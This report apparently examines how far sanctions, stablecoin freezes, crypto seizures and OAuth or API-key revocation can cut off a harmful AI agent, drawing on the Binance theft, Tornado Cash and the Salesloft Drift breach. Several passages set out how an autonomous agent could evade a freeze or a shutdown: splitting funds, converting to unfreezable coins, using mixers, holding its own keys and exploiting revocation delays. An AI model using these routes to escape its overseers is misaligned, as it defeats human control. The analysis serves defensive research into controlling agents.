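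The evidence on individuals consists of particular cases. Chloe Cina, a former Foreign Office legal adviser who had also worked in international financial institutions, told a UK Parliament committee of seeing assets move and companies restructure before a designation, and argued that any delay by ministers could matter. The FCA found that customers also moved money out of their accounts shortly after a designation. Others withdrew cash, relied on relatives and associates, or routed funds through crypto and e-money wallets. One payments firm noticed customers topping up cards with money from sanctioned Russian banks, sent through several payment processors, so it blocked the processors and froze the balances.

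Shell companies and nominees, who hold property in their own names for someone else, make the listed owner harder to find. OFAC treats a company as blocked if listed people own at least half of it, even when the company itself is not on the list. An owner can try to avoid the rule by transferring enough shares to a relative. The FCA found that firms struggled to trace ownership through several layers of companies, and that some links were discovered only through outside intelligence.

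Official figures on evasion are also delayed. In 2025, firms took an average of 116 days to report a suspected breach to the FCA after spotting it, and 35% of the breaches they reported involved activity from earlier years. The number of known cases is therefore a minimum.

Even a large freeze may not stop the activity it targets. The GAO estimated that Russia's economic growth in 2022 was about six percentage points lower than it would have been without the invasion and sanctions, but found no statistically significant difference in 2023 or 2024. Russia had oil income and other trading partners, and it continued the war. An agent that can still earn money after a freeze could likewise recover from it.

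### What a sanctions list would name

OFAC's sanctions lists name "persons". According to the Treasury Office of Inspector General, a person can be an individual or an entity, such as a company, trust or group. An AI agent is neither, so OFAC would have to list its operator or a company that runs it. OFAC could add details such as email addresses and account numbers to help banks find the right customer.

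Sanctions lists can include objects. In April 2025 the UK's list held 3,750 individuals, 968 entities and 15 ships. A ship can be identified by its hull and registration number, but a copy of an agent can start up under a new name within minutes. A freeze also requires property that belongs to someone. In *Abdul Waked Fares, et al v. John Smith, et al*, a US appeals court explained that a listing freezes a person's "property and interests in property within the United States". After OFAC sanctioned crypto software, courts had to consider whether code can be property at all.

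The importer in Case A can cancel the card and tell its bank to refuse further payments without needing sanctions. Freezing the company's whole account would also stop wages and rent. Money the agent has already spent may be harder to recover than stolen money, because the kill chain exists for fraud, and a supplier that received a genuine order for too much stock has not defrauded anyone. The importer would have to negotiate a refund.

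Case B resembles an ordinary fraud that runs through other people's accounts. In March 2025, a Missouri pensioner buying a property sent over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, and the FBI's team had it frozen. The account's owner was the victim of another scam and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The following month, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The recipient's bank already knew about the fraud and alerted the sending bank, which recalled the money. Neither bank needed to know who was behind the scheme. The first freeze protected the second victim because the thieves had reused the account.

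An agent that monitors its accounts would notice the first freeze as soon as a transfer failed. Suppose it has $120,000 spread equally over accounts at six banks. If one bank freezes the $20,000 it holds and the agent then empties the other five accounts, the agent keeps $100,000. If all six banks act at once and each has a 60% chance of success, the agent keeps an average of $48,000. To coordinate the six freezes, investigators would have to link the accounts before any bank acted.

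## Freezing crypto-assets

Freezing money at six banks requires all six to cooperate, but a stablecoin issuer can block its own coins at an address by adding one entry to a list. The issuer can't freeze other assets, so an agent that first swaps the coins for bitcoin or ether keeps its money.

### How an issuer blocks an address

A stablecoin exists as entries in a token contract, a program on a blockchain that records how many coins each address holds. The contracts for the two largest stablecoins, Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC, each include a blacklist of addresses. The contract rejects any transfer from a blacklisted address, though the ledger still shows that address's balance.

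On Ethereum, Tether's contract checks only whether the sender is blocked, so a blocked address can still receive USDT but cannot spend it. Circle's contract also checks the recipient, so customers' payments to a blocked agent fail too. Each blockchain has its own copy of the contract, so the issuer has to block the address on every blockchain the agent uses.

An employee who could block addresses alone might freeze a customer by mistake or under threat. An issuer can guard against this by requiring several keyholders to approve each freeze:

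1. A victim, investigator or court gives the issuer an address.
2. One keyholder submits a request to block it. The request appears on the blockchain, where anybody can read it.
3. Other keyholders add their approvals.
4. Once enough of them have approved, the token contract adds the address to the blacklist.
5. The next transfer from that address fails.

Between the second and fourth steps, the owner can see the request and move the coins. AMLBot, a company that traces crypto-assets, reported in May 2025 that owners had moved more than $78 million in USDT during such gaps since 2017. In one example the gap lasted 44 minutes. A program that watched the blockchain for its own address would need only seconds to move its coins. Keyholders can avoid most of the delay by collecting their approvals privately and publishing them together.

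Tether can also destroy blocked coins and issue new ones to the victim. It has returned about $1.2 billion this way, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026). Circle's contract has no equivalent function.

### Why nobody can freeze bitcoin or ether

Bitcoin and ether have no issuer. Each network creates new coins under its rules to pay the computers that add blocks of transactions to the ledger. Thousands of other computers check every block, and they accept a transfer if the sender has enough coins and the signature is valid. The rules contain no blacklist, and nobody holds a key that could add one.

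The operators who produce blocks can leave out an address's transactions, but this only delays the transactions unless nearly all operators do it. If a share c of operators refuse the transactions, and the network chooses an operator at random for each block, the average wait is b/(1 − c), where b is the time between blocks. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so if 80% of operators refused, the average wait would be one minute. In 2022, the firms that built most of Ethereum's blocks left out transactions with a sanctioned program, but other firms included them.

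A network's users can also agree to change the ledger. In June 2016 an attacker drained 3.6 million ether from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. The program's rules stopped the attacker from withdrawing the ether for several weeks. In July most of the network adopted new software that moved the ether to a refund contract, while a minority refused and kept the old ledger running as a separate currency. Without the waiting period, the attacker could have sold the ether before users adopted the new software.

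Networks with fewer operators can react faster. In 2022 an attacker created 2 million BNB tokens, worth about $570 million, on a blockchain linked to the exchange Binance. The few dozen companies that ran the network halted it within hours, and the attacker got away with around $115 million, or 20% (Matthews, 2026, *World's biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*). So when only a few operators run a coin's network, they may be able to stop harmful payments even if the coin has no issuer, although halting the network stops everyone else's payments too.

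### The Binance theft of 29 October 2026

Binance suffered the largest crypto theft on record in October 2026. The thieves had gained access to an internal service that signs transfers, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Says Oct. 29 Breach Affected $6.34 Billion in Digital Assets* (2026). They used it to empty hot wallets, whose keys an exchange keeps on internet-connected systems so that it can process withdrawals automatically. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied involvement. The theft shows how issuers cope with an opponent that moves billions of dollars in minutes, though nobody has suggested that an AI agent ran it.

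The transfers began at 20:05 UTC, and most were over in about 20 minutes. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) sets out what followed, mainly from a count by the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs:

| Time (UTC) | Who acted | What they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 21:01 | Tether | 971 million USDT in the main receiving wallet; about 1.77 billion in all by 00:30 |
| 21:04 | Circle | 823 million USDC; 1.6 million more later |
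| 22:01 | Ripple | 40.5 million RLUSD, its dollar stablecoin |
| 22:10 | World Liberty Financial | 27.8 million USD1, its dollar stablecoin |
| 00:08 | Arbitrum's Security Council | 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, together worth about $30 million |

Tether's first freeze came 37 minutes after the main sweep and 56 minutes after the first transfers. A news-feed post reproduced in *Attacker gets away with up to $3 billion from Binance* (White, 2026) reported the freeze and noted that Binance had not yet made a public statement. Detection and attribution were unusually quick because billions of dollars leaving a well-known exchange in minutes are easy to notice on a public ledger.

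Ripple's freeze came an hour after Tether's, and by then the thieves had sold 48 million RLUSD. Of the 88.5 million in these two figures, 54% escaped. Ripple could not freeze the 233 million XRP, worth about $296 million, that the thieves took in the first four minutes. Although Ripple is closely associated with XRP, the coin has no blacklist.

The estimates of the overall result are close to each other:

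| Whose count | Loss | Frozen or intercepted | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs, 30 October | $6.36 billion | $2.7 billion | 42% |
| Chainalysis, by 31 October | $6.4 billion | $2.8 billion | 44% |
| Binance, 3 November | $6.34 billion | $2.85 billion | 45% |
| Elliptic, 5 November | $6.43 billion | $2.8 billion | 44% |

Chainalysis and Elliptic are blockchain-tracing companies. Leakage was between 55% and 58%, compared with 39% in the FBI's domestic bank cases in 2025. The comparison makes the banks look somewhat better than they are, because the FBI's scheme accepts only selected cases.

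Nearly all the successful freezes came early. According to TRM's Ari Redbord, Tether and Circle blocked $2.4 billion in roughly the first hour (EconoTimes, *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds*, 2026). Over the next five days, the total from all sources rose by less than half a billion dollars.

A rough calculation separates the effect of delay from the effect of what the thieves took. Issuers froze about $2.66 billion in stablecoins. Another $733 million got away: the thieves sold $325 million in USDT for ether, put $300 million into a lending service called JustLend, deposited $60 million with another lender, Aave, and sold the $48 million in RLUSD. That makes about $3.4 billion in stablecoins, of which 22% escaped. If s is the share of the loot in freezable coins and e is the share of those coins that escapes, then:

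share frozen = s × (1 − e) = 0.53 × 0.78 ≈ 42%

Even if every issuer had acted instantly (e = 0), the share frozen would have been only 53%, because the rest was in coins that no issuer could block.

### What it cost to escape a freeze

The thieves knew which coins issuers could freeze and accepted a loss to get rid of them. They sold the $325 million in USDT through UniswapX, where professional traders compete to fill orders, and through similar programs. They bought about 122,300 ether and paid roughly $2,660 each, when the market price was between $2,300 and $2,350. Chainalysis valued the ether at $285 million, so the thieves lost about 12%. Bitquery, a blockchain-data company, estimated that bad prices cost them $119 million across all their trades.

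The thieves also deposited 60 million USDT with Aave as security and borrowed about 19,760 ether, worth some $46 million. If they never repay the loan, they will have given up 23% of the deposit's value to get coins that nobody can freeze. Aave then froze the affected markets to prevent more such loans.

Coins are also harder to freeze selectively once they are deposited in a lending service, which normally pools its customers' coins at a shared address. Tether could block JustLend's address, for example, but that would also freeze the USDT of everyone else who had deposited there.

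A loss of 12% is unlikely to deter a thief, who paid nothing for the coins. The thieves lost that much because they had to sell hundreds of millions of dollars' worth within hours. An agent with a small amount to sell would lose far less. For example, the importer's agent in Case A has $5,000 in stablecoins and could normally swap them for ether on an automated exchange at a cost of well under 1%.

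### Arbitrum's transfer without the holder's key

Arbitrum is a network that runs on top of Ethereum to make transactions cheaper. Its token, ARB, has no blacklist, and neither does ether. But Arbitrum has a 12-member Security Council, and any nine members can change the network's software in an emergency.

Normally an Arbitrum address can send coins only if its owner signs the transfer. Transactions can also reach the network through an "inbox", a contract on Ethereum that passes them along with the sender's address. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) describes how the council temporarily replaced the inbox with a version that could submit unsigned transactions. The council used it to send two transactions from the thieves' address, which moved the ether and ARB to a holding address that the thieves' private key could not control.

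The council finished about four hours after the theft began and recovered 0.5% of the stolen funds. It had used the same power in April 2026 against a thief who robbed KelpDAO, another crypto project. The legal status of the coins is still unsettled, and token holders may have a say in it.

Many other networks could probably do the same. L2BEAT, a website that monitors networks built on Ethereum, lists 79 out of 83 whose operators can change the software without giving users time to withdraw first. An agent that keeps its ether on one of these cheaper networks has to trust the people who control the upgrades, but it can avoid them by moving the ether to Ethereum's main network, which has no such council.

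### Bybit and Bitget

The same North Korean group is blamed for robbing another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. The thieves took about $1.46 billion, almost all of it in ether, from a cold wallet, whose keys an exchange keeps offline. They did it by tampering with the website on which Bybit's staff approved transfers, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026). Novaknown reports that about $43 million, or 3%, was frozen and that investigators later lost track of more than $1 billion.

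Novaknown concludes that Binance did better because of what the thieves stole, which is convincing because s was close to zero at Bybit. But it goes too far in concluding that the response made no difference. Ripple lost more than half of the RLUSD by acting an hour later than Tether, so speed matters once a thief holds coins that an issuer can block.

A late freeze may catch little of the stolen money. Thieves robbed the exchange Bitget in September 2026 and had reportedly swapped most of the proceeds by the time issuers acted, leaving only about $318,000 to freeze. Coins that escape a freeze still leave a public trail. Chainalysis later traced some of the Binance money to the same place as money from Bitget, which helped it identify the culprits.

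### What has happened to the rest

On 23 November the US government began forfeiture proceedings against more than $1.1 billion of the stolen assets, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). The Korea Daily's *Binance Hack* (2026) puts the amount at $1.15 billion in USDC, much more than Circle froze on the night of the theft.

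Binance also went to court in Abu Dhabi. Unchained's *Abu Dhabi Ruling Gives Binance a Legal Path to Reclaim Billions* (2026) reports that the court ordered 18 companies, including Circle, to keep the stolen tokens frozen until a hearing on 1 December. The issuers had frozen them almost three weeks before that order became public. A court order therefore matters less for starting a freeze than for stopping issuers from lifting it and deciding who gets the money.

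The bitcoin and ether remained out of reach. On 30 October, TRM counted more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin still held by the thieves, together worth about $2.4 billion. Binance has since sent legal notices in English, Korean and Chinese to bitcoin wallets by attaching them to bitcoin transactions. *Binance's Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the targeted wallets held about 21,543 bitcoin, worth roughly $1.6 billion, with 85% of it in 19 wallets. That is 3,273 more bitcoin than TRM counted in October, so the thieves may have converted some of their other coins into bitcoin.

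The notices cannot stop the coins from moving. They will probably be used against whoever receives the coins next, because an exchange that accepts bitcoin from one of those wallets will find it hard to claim ignorance. Redbord made a similar point the day after the theft, saying that further recovery depends on finding the money at exchanges in time for authorities to secure it.

### What the law requires of issuers

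The main US law on stablecoins is the GENIUS Act. Congress passed it in July 2025, and it takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. Under the act, a company may issue payment stablecoins in the United States only if it is technically able to obey lawful orders to seize, freeze or destroy its coins, and does obey them. American exchanges may not offer a foreign company's stablecoin unless that company meets the same condition.

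A lawful order under the Act must come from a court or an authorised federal agency, be open to review or appeal, and specify the coins or accounts with "reasonable particularity". An order to freeze everything an AI agent owns would probably fail this last test unless it listed the agent's addresses, and the agent can create new ones for free. The Act sets no deadline in minutes or hours. Tether and Circle acted within an hour because they chose to, and an issuer that waited for a court order would have been much slower. But a company that freezes on suspicion will sometimes block the wrong person.

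Some dollar-pegged tokens cannot be frozen this way. DAI, for example, comes from programs that lend it against other crypto-assets, and its token contract has no blacklist. An agent could hold DAI to avoid both a freeze and the price swings of ether.

### Tornado Cash and software that nobody controls

US sanctions do not depend on an issuer's cooperation, but they have a different limit. Tornado Cash is a mixer. Users deposit a fixed amount of ether in a shared pool and keep a secret code. Later, they withdraw the same amount to a new address by proving they know a valid code, without revealing which deposit it belongs to. An observer can see every deposit and withdrawal but cannot match them.

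In 2020 the developers of Tornado Cash gave up their power to change the programs that run its pools. OFAC put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022 and included the programs' addresses. The programs became illegal for Americans to use but kept working for anyone who ignored the ban.

Six users of Tornado Cash challenged OFAC's sanctions on it in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, and a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled for them in November 2024. The law that OFAC relied on allows it to block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. The judges reasoned that property must be capable of being owned, and that nobody can own a program if nobody can alter it or prevent others from using it. They said updating the law was up to Congress. OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

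The ruling binds courts in only three states and covers only programs that nobody can change. OFAC can still sanction the people who run a mixer, or a program whose developers have kept control. Coins, unlike programs that nobody can change, are plainly property. That includes a thief's ether and the ether in an agent's wallet, even if it is unclear who owns the agent's ether. In American civil forfeiture, the government sues the property itself, so it can proceed without knowing the owner. To collect the coins, it still needs an issuer to cooperate or somebody to hand over the key.

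*Van Loon* matters for agents mainly because it leaves tools like Tornado Cash available. Even if Congress made them illegal again, a ban would deter only people and companies who fear prosecution, and the agent in Case C has nobody behind it to prosecute.

### An agent that holds its own keys

Marino and Juels's 2025 argument about agents and cryptocurrency rests on three features of blockchains: nobody can refuse a payment signed with the right key, addresses carry no names, and a smart contract keeps working after its creator has gone. A person who misuses these features can be arrested or persuaded to hand over a key, but neither is possible with an agent whose key is inside sealed hardware. They also worry that agents could use smart contracts to deal with people who have no reason to trust them, for instance by locking up a reward that pays out automatically when a stranger completes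 a task.

Suppose the agent in Case C earns $300 a day in USDC and needs $200 a day for servers and model use. If it keeps its savings in USDC, it might have $50,000 at one address after 500 days, and Circle could freeze all of it. If it instead converts each day's $100 surplus into ether for a 0.3% fee, or 30 cents, a freeze catches at most one day's income. After a freeze, the agent would have to give its customers a new address. Its costs hardly rise, so the freeze does little to stop expected revenue from covering them.

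For large sums, the Binance case supports Denton's view that exchanges and issuers remain chokepoints. The thieves have $2.4 billion that no issuer can freeze, but they cannot pay for imports with it until someone converts it. TRM is alerting exchanges to the addresses, and Coinbase, a large American exchange, was blocking transactions with the compromised wallets within a day or two of the theft.

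The Bybit case counts against Denton's argument, because more than $1 billion could no longer be traced even though every major exchange knew about the theft. An agent that needs $200 a day is much harder to catch than a state trying to launder $1 billion, since the agent's payments look like anyone else's and some suppliers accept crypto-assets directly. Denton's argument also requires the exchange to know that an address belongs to a harmful agent. In the Binance theft, this was obvious because the coins came straight from Binance's own wallets. Coins earned from willing customers would not identify an agent in this way.

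Issuers have more influence over the smart contracts that an agent may leave behind. If the pyramid scheme that Marino and Juels imagine takes USDC, Circle can blacklist the contract's address so that new victims' payments fail. If it takes USDT on Ethereum, Tether can freeze the address to stop the scheme from paying anyone, but victims can still send it money, so someone has to warn them. If it takes ether, there is no issuer that can block payments to or from the contract.

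## Revoking API keys and OAuth tokens

The service that issues an API key or OAuth token can stop accepting it, whereas nobody can cancel the private key to a crypto wallet. Revocation can therefore cut an agent off from a mailbox, a model or a cloud account even when nobody can freeze its money. It often takes effect within seconds, but a revoked token can keep working for an hour or more if a service checks tokens without contacting their issuer.

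### How services check keys and tokens

A service that issues API keys keeps a record of the valid ones and looks up the key that arrives with each request. To revoke a key, the service deletes the key's record, and the next request with that key fails. Large services store the records on many servers, so a revocation may take seconds or minutes to reach all of them. Many API keys have no expiry date and work until someone revokes them.

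Agents rely heavily on API keys. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a paper on credentials for agents, cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol. The analysis found that 53% of the servers relied on API keys or similar long-lived tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

OAuth access tokens come in two main forms. A reference token is a random string that means nothing by itself, so the service receiving it has to look up what it permits on the authorisation server. A self-contained token, usually in the JSON Web Token format, includes the account, the permissions, the expiry time and the authorisation server's digital signature. The service checks the signature with the server's public key, which it already has. It normally doesn't contact the server, so it doesn't detect that a token has been revoked.

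*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a standard way for a service to ask the authorisation server whether a token is still active. The service may cache the reply to reduce traffic, but a token revoked in the meantime keeps working until the service asks again.

Programs send refresh tokens only to the authorisation server, which can check its records before it issues a new access token. Revoking the refresh token therefore limits how long the agent can continue, even if its current access token still works.

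| Credential | How the service or issuer checks it | When revocation takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| API key | Looks it up in its own records | Usually within seconds or minutes |
| Refresh token | The authorisation server looks it up | At the next attempt to get an access token |
| Reference access token | The service asks the authorisation server | At the next live check |
| Self-contained access token | The service checks the signature and expiry time itself | When the token expires, unless the issuer warns the service |

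Microsoft says its Azure DevOps service for software developers may take up to an hour to respond to the deletion of a user's account if the issuer sends no warning. In that case, the service waits for the existing access token to expire.

### What the revocation standards require

Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, also known as RFC 7009, set out how a program can cancel its own token:

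1. The program sends the token to the authorisation server and identifies itself.
2. The server checks that it issued the token to that program.
3. The server invalidates the token.
4. If this was a refresh token, the server should also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant, provided it supports doing so.
5. The server reports success, even if the token was already invalid.

The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. When a program revokes an access token, the server can choose whether to revoke the refresh token too.

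The standard is meant for cancelling tokens after a user logs out or uninstalls an app, and Lodderstedt and colleagues say it is not generally intended as a defence against theft. The criminal's software in Case B would never send a request to cancel its own tokens. In Case A, the importer can normally withdraw the whole grant in the email provider's account settings, without relying on the agent's software.

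A company's security team may need to cancel tokens that another company issued. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard request for this. The team sends the authorisation server a user's email address or other identifier. The server must revoke all of that user's refresh tokens and make the user sign in again before it issues new ones. It should also invalidate access tokens, but it may report success without doing so. A success message means only that the server has begun to carry out the request.

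The request names a user, so it would disconnect that user's own devices and every other agent working for them. Anyone who gained the ability to send these requests could lock out a whole company, so Parecki recommends tight limits on who may send them and for which users. The draft was one person's proposal with no formal standing at the internet's standards body, and it expired in August 2026.

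### How services warn one another

The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for warning other services about security events. A token issuer can send a signed message to the services that accept its tokens, or let them collect messages at intervals. Two companion standards define the messages. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers session changes, such as revocation, and RISC covers account changes. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved all three standards as final in September 2025.

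Products from different companies may still not work together smoothly. The OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) records that reviewers asked for changes to the common rules for using CAEP. In September 2026 the working group agreed to revise the rules and restart the review.

Microsoft already uses this approach, under the name continuous access evaluation, in its identity service, Entra ID:

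1. An administrator revokes a user's refresh tokens.
2. Entra ID sends a warning to services such as Exchange Online, which handles email.
3. A program presents an access token that has not expired.
4. Exchange finds the warning and refuses the token.
5. The program asks Entra ID for a new token, and Entra ID requires the user to sign in again.

An agent can't get past the last step unless it has the user's password and can pass any other sign-in check. Microsoft aims to make the process nearly immediate but warns that it may take up to 15 minutes.

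The German security firm ERNW measured the delays for ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026). It tried each event three times on each of four services, sending a request every ten seconds until the service refused the token:

| Service or event | Delay |
|---|---|
| SharePoint Online and Teams | Mostly 10–40 seconds |
| Exchange Online | Often up to 5 minutes |
| Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft 365 data | A few seconds to several minutes |
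| Entra ID judges the user to be high-risk | Often 2–5 minutes, even at the faster services |
| Token used from a forbidden network location | None |
| An ordinary token, with no warning system | Up to 90 minutes |

These samples are small, but they are consistent with Microsoft's 15-minute limit. Coverage is a bigger problem than speed. ERNW obtained readable tokens for 740 Microsoft resources, and only 33 of those resources (about 4.5%) supported continuous access evaluation. The program requesting a token also has to ask for this protection, so a thief with a stolen refresh token can request an ordinary access token instead, unless the refresh token is tied to a particular device.

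Coverage is even more limited when an agent signs in as software rather than as a person. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the feature works only for requests to Microsoft Graph and excludes managed identities, which Microsoft's cloud creates for programs so that developers don't have to store passwords. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes how an administrator can mark an app as compromised, which revokes its access if its tokens support the feature. Another rule can then block anyone from signing in to it.

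Deleting an app's identity may not immediately stop its access tokens from working. *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* (michev.info) describes a test in which a token kept working for up to 24 hours after Entra ID issued it, even though the tester had deleted the app's identity.

A revocation message can also arrive without taking effect. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) built a system in which agents reached their tools through eight gateways. Two receivers accepted revocation messages, and each passed them on to four of the gateways. When the researchers cut the link between one receiver and its gateways, that receiver still acknowledged and stored the message, but its four gateways let through all 112 calls they received, out of 225 calls in total.

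The share of nearly half results from how the researchers divided the calls, so it does not show how often such faults happen. In another experiment, an agent chose its own calls. When revocation worked, the gateways refused all 31 calls the agent made afterwards. When the researchers introduced the fault, the gateways allowed 344 calls, and the agent changed files or databases 145 times. Someone responding to an emergency should therefore test whether the agent's requests fail rather than rely on an acknowledgement.

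### Fifty more minutes in the importer's mailbox

Suppose the importer's agent in Case A starts sending suppliers one abusive email a minute. The agent received a 60-minute access token at minute 0. At minute 10 the importer withdraws the OAuth grant, and the email provider immediately invalidates the refresh token. But the access token is self-contained and the mail server does not check for revocation, so the agent can use the mailbox for another 50 minutes and send 50 more emails.

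If access tokens lasted five minutes, the agent would lose access by minute 15. In general, a token that lasts L minutes can work for up to L minutes after revocation, and for L/2 on average if revocation comes at a random moment. With a live check on every request, the agent's next email would fail.

Both changes make more work for the authorisation server. Suppose the provider serves 10,000 agents, each making one request a second around the clock, and the authorisation server then fails for 30 minutes:

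| Design | Longest use after revocation | Load on the authorisation server | Effect of the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, no check | 60 minutes | About 3 requests a second | Half the agents lose access at some point |
| 5-minute token, no check | 5 minutes | About 33 a second | All lose access within 5 minutes |
| 60-minute token, reply stored for 1 minute | 1 minute | About 170 a second | All lose access within 1 minute |
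| 60-minute token, live check every time | Until the next request | About 10,000 a second | All lose access at once |

The mail server could accept tokens without checking them during an outage, but then a revoked token would work again. Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable without removing the risk. ERNW notes that Entra ID does not support introspection, because Microsoft considers checking every request too much overhead.

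Warnings avoid most of this load because the issuer sends a message only when something changes. Microsoft explains that they also let the issuer use longer-lived tokens, so programs can keep working when the issuer is briefly unavailable. Microsoft's tokens can last up to 28 hours if they support continuous access evaluation. If a warning fails to arrive, such a token could work for more than a day after being stolen. ERNW found such long lifetimes at only seven of the 33 resources.

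The importer can stop the emails without waiting for the token to expire by signing in to its cloud account and shutting down the rented server that runs the agent. This works only if nobody has copied the token elsewhere. Revoking the cloud API key would not stop the emails, because it only prevents the agent from using that key to start or change machines.

Undoing a mistaken stop can take longer than imposing it. Microsoft says that after an administrator re-enables a disabled user, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the account, and Exchange takes 35 to 40 minutes.

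### How long exposed credentials stay valid

The delays described so far begin when somebody decides to revoke a credential, but many owners of exposed credentials never revoke them. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed secrets such as passwords and API keys, retests valid secrets that it has found in public code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports that 64% of those from 2022 still worked in January 2026, as did 66% from 2023, 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025. If the years are comparable, owners who don't revoke a secret soon after exposing it usually never do.

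Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, tested what happens when somebody warns the owners. They searched about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working credentials for 14 providers, including Amazon's cloud service, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe. These had been publicly visible for an average of 12 months. The researchers emailed the affected organisations, advised them to remove and revoke the credentials, and then kept testing:

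| Time since the first emails | Credentials still working |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | 1,175 |
| Day 14 | 865 |
| Day 172 | 660 |

After two weeks, exposures had fallen by half, but 74% of the credentials still worked. After nearly six months, 56% still worked. The emails reached only about 71% of the websites, so some owners probably never saw a warning. But many who did see one deleted the credential from the page instead of revoking it, because deleting was easier. Anyone who had already copied the credential could still use it.

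Owners sometimes don't revoke a key because they fear breaking something. A company may use the same key in several programs, and all of them fail if it revokes the key before replacing it. Some owners also told Demir and colleagues that their keys were harmless, but several then learned that the keys allowed more than they had thought.

These figures reflect neglect more than how quickly keys can be revoked in an emergency. An owner who sees a criminal's agent running up a bill has a much stronger reason to revoke the key. The provider can also revoke it without waiting for the owner, and Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure disable some publicly exposed keys or alert their owners.

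### Salesloft Drift: one integration, hundreds of customers

In August 2025, intruders used OAuth tokens stolen from one company to enter the systems of hundreds of others. Salesloft, a sales-software company, owned Drift, an AI chat service that businesses put on their websites. Many of those businesses had connected Drift to their customer databases at Salesforce, so Drift held a token for each of them. The intruders had first broken into Salesloft's account at the code host GitHub, and had later taken the tokens from Drift's cloud systems.

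According to Google's threat-intelligence team, the thieves copied data from Salesforce customers between about 8 and 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Google estimated that the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations. The revocation required no action from them, because all the tokens belonged to one app and Salesforce could refuse them together.

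The revocation still came 12 days after the thefts began, and the thieves had finished copying data by then. It also covered only Drift's connection to Salesforce. On 28 August Google reported that the thieves had stolen tokens for Drift's other connections and had used some on 9 August to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as compromised.

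The stolen data contained more credentials, because customers had pasted passwords and keys into support messages. Cloudflare, an internet-infrastructure company, found 104 of its own API tokens in the data and replaced them all, though it had seen no suspicious use of them. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable these other credentials, so each affected company had to search its own records for secrets and revoke them one at a time.

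An agent with access to many customers' accounts could cause the same kind of damage. The services it connects to could cut it off quickly, but only once they knew which app to block. Drift's legitimate users also lost their connections, and Salesloft took the whole product offline in early September.

### Copies, forgotten grants and open sessions

Revoking a key disables every copy of it, while deleting it from one computer leaves any copies elsewhere working. GitGuardian studied data that malware had collected from 6,943 machines and found that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. An agent with a powerful cloud key may also have used it to create a second key, which has its own record and still works after the first is revoked.

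Forgotten grants are harder to find because they can be at any service where a user once clicked "approve". The importer might withdraw the agent's access to the orders mailbox but forget that an employee connected it to a shared calendar six months earlier. An authorisation server can list the grants it has issued, but no central list covers the grants from all servers.

Some services check a token only when a connection or session begins, so revoking it has no effect until the session ends or the service closes it. In Microsoft's Office apps, for example, someone editing a document with others may keep access until they close the document or the app. An agent that signed in through a web browser may have a session cookie, a separate credential the website issued at sign-in. Cancelling an OAuth grant doesn't necessarily cancel the cookie.

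The most serious failure is the theft of a signing key, the secret key an issuer uses to sign self-contained tokens. A thief can use it to make new tokens for any account the key covers. Services accept these tokens because their signatures are valid, and revoking a victim's grants does not stop the thief from making more. The issuer has to replace the key and make every service stop trusting the old one. Legitimate tokens signed with the old key then stop working too, and programs must get new ones.

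In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge tokens and read email at 22 organisations, including the US State Department, according to the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board. The thefts began in May, the State Department noticed them in mid-June, and Microsoft had blocked the key by the end of June. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and should have retired it in 2021, but had stopped replacing such keys after the manual process contributed to a major cloud outage.

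## Stopping work already delegated or under way

Revoking an agent's token stops only requests that still need it. The agent may already have given tasks to sub-agents with their own tokens, queued a job, or placed an order that a supplier's system has accepted but not yet carried out. If the importer's agent in Case A has scheduled a payment for Friday, revoking its token on Thursday may not stop the payment.

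Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use the word "carrier" for anything that can keep an agent's authority in effect after the agent stops. Their examples include timers, reservations and records of requests to retry later. An agent can create many carriers while a revocation is spreading. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calculates that a program making 100 calls a second could make 6,000 unauthorised calls during a 60-second delay in revocation.

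### When a revocation is complete

After an issuer records a revocation, it can take considerable time for every service to receive it and start refusing the agent. Even after they all refuse it, jobs they accepted earlier may still run, so the revocation is complete only when neither the agent nor those jobs can have any further effect.

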